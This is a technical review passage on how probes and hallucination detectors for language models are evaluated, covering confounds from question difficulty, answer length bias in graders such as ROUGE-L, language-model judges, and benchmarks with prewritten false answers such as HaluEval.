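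The direction's poor results on GSM8K suggest that it doesn't measure difficulty in general. Its AUROC on these word problems was between 0.50 and 0.60, and choosing a better layer never raised it above 0.68. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately, but the direction worked well on short calculations, so the division can't simply be between facts and arithmetic.

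Familiarity explains the pattern better. GSM8K's problems use everyday words, so their wording looks familiar even when the reasoning is hard. Ashuach and colleagues' test with only the names and nouns of each question fell to chance on a similar set of word problems, which supports this explanation. The prompt may also have contributed. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 36% of GSM8K, so low for a model of its size that it was probably answering without writing out the steps.

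The direction also gave its lowest scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know", and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that it measures confidence. The scores could reflect the model's own familiarity with the subject, which would make the signal model-specific, but they could equally reflect how famous the subject is. The transfer test can't separate these explanations, because familiarity and fame rise together in both the old and new datasets.

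### How clearly hidden states represent difficulty

A probe can rely on difficulty only if the hidden states represent it. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how well hidden states do this, using about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a contest series for school students. Each problem has a human difficulty score calculated from students' results on it, much as chess players are rated from their wins and losses.

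For comparison, they defined a problem's difficulty for a model by its success rate,

success rate = correct answers / answers sampled

with 50 samples per problem for the smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. They then trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One set of probes predicted human difficulty and the other predicted the model's own success rate. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which measures how well a predicted ranking matches the real one. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

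| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: word counts | Success rate: probe | Success rate: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

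Human difficulty is therefore easy to read from the hidden states of all these models, so any probe trained on correctness could use it as a shortcut. The probes for human difficulty also beat word counts by about 0.1, so a word-count baseline will miss some of the difficulty that a correctness probe can use. A correctness probe's lead over such a baseline may reflect general difficulty as well as model-specific information.

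The lower correlations for the success rate don't have to mean that the hidden states contain less information about it. If a model gets nearly every problem right, most problems share the same success rate and no prediction can match that ranking closely. For a simple right-or-wrong label, the highest Spearman correlation that a predictor without ties can reach is

highest correlation = √(3p(1 − p))

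where p is the share of wrong answers. The limit is 0.79 if 30% are wrong but only 0.52 if 10% are. Success rates based on five samples take more than two values, so their limit is somewhat higher, but it falls in the same way as a model improves. More reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more accurate, so this could account for part of the drop from 0.58 to 0.40.

AUROC has no such limit, but it also fell with more reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues used linear probes to predict whether the most common of five answers was right, and AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. But these figures are averages over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B got 28 of those right at the highest reasoning setting, so AUROC on that set depends on how the probe ranked the two wrong answers against the 28 right ones. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, average AUROC fell only from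 0.79 to 0.76.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the models represent their own difficulty separately from human difficulty. Their main evidence is that probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did at every level of reasoning. The correlation between the probes' predictions and human difficulty also fell with more reasoning, from about 0.65 to 0.45.

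This shows that the probes do more than reproduce what students find hard, but they may still detect nothing specific to one model, because language models may share difficulties that students don't have. For example, every model that receives only text could fail a problem that depends on a diagram. A probe that recognised such problems would predict success better than human difficulty scores do, and would work equally well for other models. The relevant baseline is the success rate of other language models on the same problems. On MATH, another set of competition problems, Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states predicted success about as well as the target model's own, which suggests that much of what these probes detect is difficulty shared among models.

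The probes are still useful for choosing a cheap model for an easy problem, which requires a good estimate of difficulty, whether or not the estimate is specific to the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each MATH problem to one of five models or settings, and matched the accuracy of the best one at about 70% lower cost.

### Two attempts at the same question

Difficulty can't help a predictor choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A score computed from the question alone is the same for both answers, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. Comparing answers within one question also controls for topic, fame and question type, without anyone having to measure them.

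This test doesn't work for a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question, because that state is identical for both attempts. The probe has to read part of the model's answer, so it can pick up clues from the wording. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, uses a probe that reads only the beginning of an answer, to minimize these clues.

The model is Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Each logic question gives facts and if-then rules, and the model must label a statement as true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and averaged the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin then used a set of text rules to remove answers that stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

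An earlier version of the test included everything up to the line where the model gives its final answer. Of 1,557 answers that Kirin later checked, 56% already contained the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one.

Across 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. But those probabilities are a weak baseline. Two simple features of the question, prompt length and the number of proof steps, reached 0.686 on the same answers.

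Kirin then collected 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined the token probabilities with six features of the question: the length of the prompt, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline runs from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval also depends on an arbitrary detail of how the software divides the questions for cross-validation, and 16 of 31 random divisions gave an interval entirely above zero.

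The baseline is demanding in one respect, because it uses the correct option, which nobody knows for a new question. Kirin included the correct option because a probe can find it in the hidden states at this stage. Otherwise, a probe might beat the baseline by using, for example, the fact that the model does better when the correct option is "true", which is also a shortcut.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question gave a clearer result. The held-out data contained 73 such pairs, from 43 questions. The table shows how often each predictor scored the right answer higher.

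| Predictor | Right answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 74% |
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 52% |
| Word and character counts from the same text | 75% |
| DeBERTa, a text classifier fine-tuned on the same text | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the same text | 62% |

The probe's AUROC on these pairs was 0.740, with a 95% interval from 0.636 to 0.831. A score this far above 0.5 means the probe detects something besides difficulty. Kirin obtained 237 pairs by scoring every answer with a probe trained on other questions, and the probe ranked 71% of them correctly.

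The text classifiers show that this information need not be specific to the model's hidden states. A classifier that counted words and short character strings in the question and the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe. On the earlier set of questions, the probe beat DeBERTa by 0.096 when Kirin used all the pairs, but DeBERTa scored slightly higher on that set's 57 held-out pairs (0.754 against 0.719). The hidden states may contain information that the text lacks, but these experiments don't show that they do.

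How early an answer reaches its conclusion may explain much of what the probe and the text classifiers detect. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached a conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. The conclusion nearly always came after the 48 tokens given to the probe, so the opening words must have contained some sign that an early conclusion was coming, perhaps a more hurried style. A probe that detects hurried answers would work on this task because Ouro-RLTT's hurried answers tend to be wrong, but it would fail wherever they don't. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it should be repeated on new data.

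The result hasn't yet extended to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K (interval 45.0% to 61.3%) and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (interval 46.2% to 67.3%). Both intervals include chance and a moderate effect. Timing hardly distinguished right from wrong answers on GSM8K, which fits the idea that timing drove the result on the logic task.

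Comparing sampled answers also leaves out many of the errors that matter most. A question contributes a pair only if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others, which was true of 43 of the 326 held-out questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is no right answer to compare it with. A probe could therefore do well on this test and still miss every error the model makes consistently, such as always answering that Obama was born in Chicago.

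### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use a design that can include consistent errors. They rank complete candidate answers to a factual question and define how well a model knows the answer as

knowledge of q = pairs where the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer to q

This is AUROC calculated within one question, except for how it treats ties. External knowledge is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to an answer's tokens, and internal knowledge from the scores of a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Across three open models, internal knowledge was higher by an average of 40% in relative terms. For some questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

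As with Kirin's pairs, question difficulty can't explain these rankings, but features of the answers can, because the classifier reads each candidate in full. Candidates differ in length, specificity and how famous the person or place is. If right answers tend to be fuller names than wrong ones, a classifier can learn to score fuller names higher and will rank many pairs correctly without using any knowledge of the facts.

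The word-embedding control in *FACTCHECKMATE* gives a rough idea of how much the words of an answer reveal about whether it is correct. The network in this control read only word embeddings, which contain none of the model's computation on the question. Its accuracy on MedMCQA was 52.3% with the question alone and 63.9% with the model's answer added. Alnuhait and colleagues didn't compare answers to the same question, so part of this gain may come from other sources, such as the type of answer a question calls for.

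The most striking cases in *Inside-Out* are the questions that the model never answered correctly, but they are also the most exposed to shortcuts based on the form of an answer. The model didn't produce the right answer, so someone had to supply it. An answer taken from a database may differ in form from the model's own attempts, for example by including a middle name or a punctuation mark, and a classifier could use that difference to pick it out.

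The comparison between internal and external knowledge also favours the classifier, because it is trained on labelled answers and the token probabilities are not. A better baseline would be a text classifier trained on the same labels and given the same questions and candidates. A probe on another model's hidden states would be a stricter baseline still, since that model may also encode some of the correct answers. If a probe on the target model's hidden states ranked the candidates better than both baselines, question difficulty and the visible form of the answers would be unlikely explanations.

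## Answer length: when the grader and the detector share a bias

A detector of wrong answers can score well by predicting the grader's mistakes. This can happen when some feature of the answer affects both the detector's output and the grader's errors. The best-documented such feature is length. Some common graders reject correct answers for being long.

One of these graders is ROUGE-L, which measures how far an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. Its usual score is

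F1 = 2c / (m + n)

where m is the number of words in the reference answer, n is the number in the model's answer, and c is the number that they share in the same order. The answer counts as right if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), by Janiak and colleagues, uses the example of a question asking when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference answer "1813". A twelve-word reply giving that year is correct by that reference, but its ROUGE-L F1 score is 2/13, or about 0.15, so it fails a threshold of 0.3. At that threshold, ROUGE-L rejects every answer longer than five words when the reference is one word.

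### How grading errors can raise a score

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how grading errors affect AUROC. They studied uncertainty methods, which give each answer a score g that should be higher when the model is less sure. A correctness probe becomes one of these methods if we use its estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Let h be 1 if an answer is really right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ĥ be the grader's label. For two randomly drawn answers i and j,

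true AUROC = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | hᵢ = 1, hⱼ = 0)

measured AUROC = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | ĥᵢ = 1, ĥⱼ = 0)

Researchers want to know the first quantity but can only calculate the second.

If the grader's errors are independent of g once we know whether the answer is really right, they only add noise. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

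measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor. If a + b is greater than 1, the methods keep their order, apart from sampling error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula for labels that flip at random. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, flipping 10% of the labels lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74.

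Errors that depend on g can change the ranking of methods. A method scores higher if it gives high uncertainty to the correct answers that the grader rejects, and lower if it gives them low uncertainty.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half are correct and half are long, with length unrelated to correctness. The grader wrongly rejects 40% of the long correct answers and makes no other mistakes.

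| Answers | Number | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Short and wrong | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Long and wrong | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A rule that simply prefers short answers has a true AUROC of 0.50. But short answers now make up 25 of the 40 marked right and 25 of the 60 marked wrong, so its measured AUROC is

½ + ½ × (25/40 − 25/60) ≈ 0.60

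If the same ten errors were split equally between short and long answers, the rule would stay at 0.50. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 and no connection to length would score 0.58 in both cases. With the biased grader, the rule therefore outranks the detector, even though the rule contains no information about correctness.

Probes are especially vulnerable to this bias because they are trained on the grader's labels as well as scored against them. A probe can reduce its training error by using a direction that tracks length, and the same direction will also raise its score on the test set. The hidden state at the end of an answer very likely contains some information about the answer's length. The hidden state at the end of the question comes before the answer, but a probe there may still pick out questions that tend to get long answers.

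### Changing only the grader

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods, including probes, with seven graders. Four models of about 7 billion parameters answered each question from four datasets in one brief but complete sentence. Some graders measured word overlap between the answer and the reference, as ROUGE-L does, others compared their embeddings, and the rest were language-model judges that decided whether the two matched.

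Two baselines used only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters. They were competitive with the other methods under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last under the language-model judges. The relative performance of probes and of two scores based on token probabilities also varied greatly with the grader. One score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, each of which is below 1, so longer answers tend to look less certain. The other, perplexity, averages over the tokens to reduce this effect.

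The ranking alone doesn't show which graders are right, so four people checked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The language-model judges agreed with them most, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that measures only recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The ranking of methods was more stable under these graders than under the others.

Extra words don't lower recall, so listing several guesses can raise a model's score. Orgad and colleagues' grading rule guards against this by requiring the reference answer to appear before any wrong alternative. A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference lacks this protection and could bias grading towards long answers.

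The human annotators would have repeated any error caused by an incomplete answer key, because they compared each answer with the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge.

### Detectors that lose their lead

Janiak and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models for the briefest possible answers, then graded them with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average AUROC over NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD for prompts without example answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers, and EigenScore measures how much their hidden states vary.

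| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

Answer length outperforms every other detector for both models when ROUGE-L grades the answers, but falls well behind semantic entropy, the best detector, when the judge grades them. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. ROUGE-L therefore marked wrong at least four fifths of the answers that the judge marked correct.

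The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage uses the lower score as its base. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, though perplexity lost about three quarters of its margin over chance. The paper's conclusion refers to steep drops across all methods, but some scores in its results rose. Under the judge, for example, perplexity for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832.

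Janiak and colleagues didn't test trained probes, but three of their detectors use hidden states, and two of those closely tracked answer length. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For eRank, which measures how many directions an answer's hidden states spread over, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.80. Part of this is mechanical, since three hidden states can't span more than three directions. A detector that correlates with length can still contain other information, and outperforming length would be evidence of that. But with Mistral on NQ-Open, eRank scored slightly lower than length under ROUGE-L, 0.925 compared with 0.934.

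Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) had earlier found, in *Semantic Uncertainty*, that changing the grader had almost no effect on AUROC for TriviaQA, although it changed the models' accuracy considerably. That result may hold only when the models' answers resemble the short reference answers. When Janiak and colleagues added five example answers to the prompt, the length baseline for Llama fell only from 0.692 to 0.671 between graders.

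Researchers can also make a method look good by choosing its grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty scores and picked the most favourable grader for each. Answer length then ranked in the top three in 56% of comparisons, up from 31% when they averaged over several judges.

### When long answers really are worse

Length still predicted errors in many of these comparisons after the researchers switched to a judge. Some of this could come from biases in the judges, but long answers can also be less accurate.

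Refusals are one possible reason, because Janiak and colleagues counted them as wrong and a refusal is often longer than a name or date. But they can't be the whole explanation. Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions when the prompt included example answers, yet length had an AUROC of 0.729 against the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others.

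Longer texts can be more likely to contain an error simply because they have more sentences. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing an error, a five-sentence response has a 23% chance of at least one, and a 20-sentence response has a 64% chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RAGTruth, a dataset that marks unsupported claims in generated text. For one model, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

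Whether longer answers are better or worse depends on the task. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K's math word problems fell as answers got longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. The quality of summaries rose slightly with length, and translations showed no clear trend.

A detector using only response length can perform nearly as well as one with more features. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier using only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the type of case raised this to 0.858. But on narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length alone scored 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

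When answer length is really related to error, it is useful for flagging mistakes. But it isn't evidence that the model knows when it is wrong, because length can be measured from the answer alone. The same applies to other visible features of the answer, and *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten of them together matched or beat probes on hidden states.

### Which control removes which effect

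Better labels remove the grading artifact as long as the remaining labeling errors don't depend on length, but they don't remove any real connection between length and correctness. In the example with 100 answers, an accurate grader would bring the preference for short answers back to 0.50. On RAGTruth, a perfect grader would still find more errors in longer responses.

A length-only baseline measures how much a detector could gain from both effects together, but it removes neither. Running it with two graders gives a rough idea of the effects' relative size. For Mistral in the table above, about two thirds of the baseline's margin over chance disappeared when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. The rest is a real correlation, a bias that the judge shares, or both. The baseline should be able to fit a curve as well as a straight line, because the relationship isn't always linear. In *HalluCXR*, the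 shortest fifth of responses contained more hallucinations than the next fifth, after which the rate rose steadily.

Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length prevents a detector from using length to score higher. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched answers within narrow length ranges for four models and two datasets. A length-only classifier then scored between 0.500 and 0.530, so length could explain very little of the other detectors' success.

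Matching answers by length doesn't correct the grader's labels. Among the 50 long answers in the worked example, the grader still marks ten correct ones as wrong. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 and no connection to length would score only 0.71 on those 50 answers. A thorough test therefore needs both accurate labels and matched lengths. If the two answers in each pair also respond to the same question, the detector can't raise its score by detecting how hard the question is.

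Grouping answers into a few broad length ranges is a weaker form of matching. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a detector based on a model's internal states had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each length quartile. Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the detector's success. But answers in the longest quartile range from 174 to 854 characters, so the detector could still use the large differences in length within that group.

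Instead of matching answers, researchers can adjust the detector's scores. Vashurin and colleagues fit one line that predicts a method's uncertainty from length and another that predicts the quality of the answer from length. They then calculate

corrected uncertainty = original uncertainty − uncertainty predicted from length − quality predicted from length

The first subtraction removes the trend with length. The second restores the part of that trend that reflects real differences in quality, since subtracting a lower predicted quality leaves a higher uncertainty. The second subtraction is sensible for flagging errors, but a test of self-knowledge should leave it out because it gives the detector credit for length. It also requires an unbiased measure of quality, and using ROUGE-L would bring back the grading artifact.

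Correcting for length can raise a probe's score as well as lower it. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the correction raised one probe's AUROC from 0.466 to 0.510, still close to chance, because the probe's correlation with length had been lowering its score.

A good detector's score will show some correlation with length whenever wrong answers really are longer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the detector is biased. *The First Token Knows* (2026) removes the effect of correctness from both the score and length before correlating them. For a confidence score on PopQA, this shrank the correlation from about −0.14 to −0.03. On TriviaQA, it stayed close to −0.18 for two of three models. This check inherits any bias in the correctness labels it uses.

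### Names, numbers and job titles

The kind of answer a question calls for can also affect both the model's accuracy and the grader's. Seo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B did much better on Mintaka's yes-or-no questions than on its numerical ones. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that all the tested models had relatively low accuracy on Japanese quiz questions with numerals as answers. Many of these questions require the model to list and count things, such as the US states with a coastline.

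The presence of a number doesn't always help to separate hallucinated answers from faithful ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that it didn't help in a set of finance questions, but that length did, since the hallucinated answers were about twice as long on average.

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how grading is affected by whether the answer is a name, place, job, date, number, year or other text, using 4,193 questions about supplied passages. Exact matching accepts only answers identical to the reference, so it can reject "93.5%" when the reference is "93.5". Language-model judges graded numbers particularly well and job titles less well. Ho and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because simple matching already grades them well.

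As with incomplete answer keys, a probe could exploit these differences just by recognising the type of question. Computing AUROC within each answer type would prevent this, whereas matching answers by length would not. The faulty labels would still distort the within-type AUROC.

### What language-model judges get wrong

Language-model judges are usually the best automatic graders for free-text answers, but their quality varies. Ho and colleagues compared three of them with human decisions on 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.75 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.65 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.40 for a word-overlap F1 score and 0.22 for exact matching.

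Janiak and colleagues' judge also made noticeable errors. They checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. Human annotators found that 26% of the answers the judge marked wrong were right, compared with 60% for ROUGE-L. Both error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary answers because of how the sample was chosen.

A judge's errors may also depend on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* compared its detector with an external language-model judge, whose errors had a correlation of 0.17 with text length. That judge didn't supply the labels, but a grader with the same tendency would favour some detectors over others.

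Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same model is used as the judge and as part of the detector, its mistakes could affect both the judge's grades and the detector's predictions, which would inflate the detector's score. Ho and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model, but they didn't test detectors. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human decisions before using it on a new task.

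Even an unbiased judge adds uncertainty, because its decisions can vary with the prompt or between runs. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, an AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04. That is larger than the self-probe advantages of about 0.02 that Ashuach and colleagues measured with other graders, although two detectors scored on the same labels share some of the error. Averaging the AUROC over four varied judges roughly halves the standard deviation, with little further benefit beyond about ten judges, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

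Tasks with exactly checkable answers don't need a judge. A program can compare numerical answers to mathematics problems or run tests on computer code, and response length has no direct effect on the result. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* uses exact matching for this reason, but notes that the program marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer. When long responses are more likely to end without a recognisable answer, length can again predict the grader's mistakes.

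## Benchmarks with prewritten answers: detecting how a false answer was made

Many datasets for testing error detectors come with prewritten answers. The probed model reads a question and an answer, and researchers save its hidden states at the answer's tokens as if the model had generated them. This procedure, known as teacher forcing, is convenient because it provides equal numbers of right and false answers, and nobody has to grade them because each was labeled when it was written.

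In a benchmark with prewritten answers, the label describes text the model didn't write, so it stays the same whichever model reads it. A model that would have answered the question correctly still gets the label "wrong" when it is shown a false answer. The true and false answers also often come from different sources, so a probe can score well by telling the sources apart.

### How benchmark builders make false answers

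Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, one of the most widely used datasets of this kind, by taking questions and right answers from HotpotQA and asking ChatGPT for plausible false answers. They gave ChatGPT the right answer and a background passage, and described four ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the passage or misunderstanding the question. ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each question and then chose the more plausible one.

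In some of the resulting pairs, the two answers look alike. For a question about a politician's party, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". But the instructions let a false answer run about five words longer than the right one, which is a lot when the right answer is a single word. One false answer from HaluEval reads "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York", though the question asked only for a city. HotpotQA's own answers are usually a name or a short phrase, so a classifier could probably do well by treating full sentences as false.

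Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT could tell right answers from false ones only 62.6% of the time, and they suggest this is because the two look too similar. A probe may still find cues in the answers, because it learns from labelled examples and can pick up any difference that helps. ChatGPT had no training on the task and no reason to treat a full sentence as a sign of falsehood.

Benchmark builders plant errors partly because natural errors can leave some types with too few examples. *K-FinHallu*, a 2026 benchmark for financial questions in Korean, checked natural errors by having two models each answer 404 questions freely. It counted 214 hallucinated responses from GPT-4o and 68 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, spread very unevenly over five types of error. Planting errors provides enough examples of every type, but it also means that all the false answers have a common origin.

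### Natural errors and planted ones

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compared probes on the two kinds of error. The tasks were to summarise a news article, continue a conversation using a given fact, and describe a restaurant from a list of attributes. A response counted as faulty if the source material didn't support all of it.

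For the natural errors, Llama-2-13b wrote the responses and three annotators marked the unsupported parts of each. The planted errors in the news task came from summaries that people had edited by hand. In the other two tasks, the source was altered and a reference response was left unchanged. For example, deleting "pub" from a restaurant's attributes left a description calling it a pub without support.

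The table shows F1 for detecting faulty responses. The random baseline flags responses at whatever rate gives it the best F1.

| Task | Random baseline, natural errors | Trained and tested on natural | Trained on planted, tested on natural | Trained and tested on planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Conversation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

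Planted errors were easier to detect in all three tasks. F1 scores from the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common errors are. Half the responses in the planted sets were faulty, so flagging every response would give an F1 score of 0.67 there. In the conversation task, the planted errors were therefore easier to detect than the nearly equal scores suggest.

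Probes trained on planted errors also transferred poorly to natural ones. On restaurants, such a probe did no better than random flagging. Probes trained on natural errors detected planted ones well for conversation and restaurants, with F1 of 0.90 and 0.94, so the probes trained on planted errors had learned something narrower. The same test scored only 0.17 for news, which CH-Wang and colleagues think may reflect different annotation rules. The researchers didn't change the wording of the restaurant descriptions, so it can't have revealed the planted errors, but the altered attribute lists could have, for instance by being shorter than the descriptions that went with them.

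CH-Wang and colleagues also ran Llama-2-13b's responses through Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-70b and trained probes on those models' hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference in how well the probes worked. They conclude that language models know when they are hallucinating, but by the same reasoning, the 7b model knows when the 13b model is hallucinating. A simpler explanation is that all three models can compare a response with its source.

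### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that prewritten answers account for much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors with 11 other models. They class four of the datasets as teacher-forced and describe the model as answering freely in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench.

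The table gives AUROC for some of the detectors. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. SAPLMA is a logistic version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. Activation variance is a probe trained on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and SelfCheckGPT checks ten samples for contradictions. Text similarity is the control baseline.

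| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu (medicine) | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

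They conclude that high scores on the teacher-forced datasets mostly reflect the text, and that most detectors are close to chance without this advantage. They make an exception for supervised probes such as DRIFT and SAPLMA, which reach 0.91 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, they report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The general warning is sound, but "collapse" describes only a few of the detectors. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.58 even with prewritten answers. These scores were already close to chance, so they had little room to fall. Six detectors scored 0.86 or more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu retested one of these, DRIFT, on answers that the model generated itself, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

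That is the paper's most direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. New answers contain different errors and need new labels, so the task may have become harder for reasons other than the missing text cue. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because other tables in the paper give DRIFT's score on HaluEval's prewritten answers as 0.91 and 0.64. If 0.64 is right, switching to free answers made little difference.

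### A baseline that needs the answer key

The text baseline is meant to show how much a detector could learn from wording alone. Its formula is

score = cos(TF-IDF of the false answer, TF-IDF of the reference answer)

The cosine measures how similar the two answers' TF-IDF word counts are.

This formula gives one score to a pair of answers, but computing AUROC requires a score for each answer. The TruthfulQA test has 817 right and 817 false answers, apparently one of each per question. If both answers to a question receive the pair's similarity, the right and false answers have identical sets of scores and AUROC is 0.5. If the baseline instead compares each answer with the reference, a right answer identical to the reference scores 1, nearly every false answer scores lower, and AUROC should be close to 1 on every paired dataset. Neither version would produce an AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA,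 so the published scores must involve a step the formula omits.

The second version would also be a poor control. A predictor that has the reference answer can grade against it, so it would do well even on a dataset whose false answers had no stylistic traces. The 0.98 therefore doesn't measure how recognisable ChatGPT's false answers are. A better hint comes from another of the 22 detectors, which uses a few statistics of the token probabilities, including the lowest. It scored 0.87 on HaluEval, although the average token probability scored only 0.49. The lowest of many probabilities tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so this detector may have been responding to length.

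In HaluEval's standard format, Li and colleagues picked either the right or the false answer at random for each question and showed the model only that one. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, uses HaluEval in the same way. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, however, attribute the problem to prompts that contain both answers, and they describe this as how HaluEval works. A right and a false answer do appear together in two of HaluEval's instructions, but only in worked examples that showed ChatGPT how to write false answers and how to choose between its candidates.

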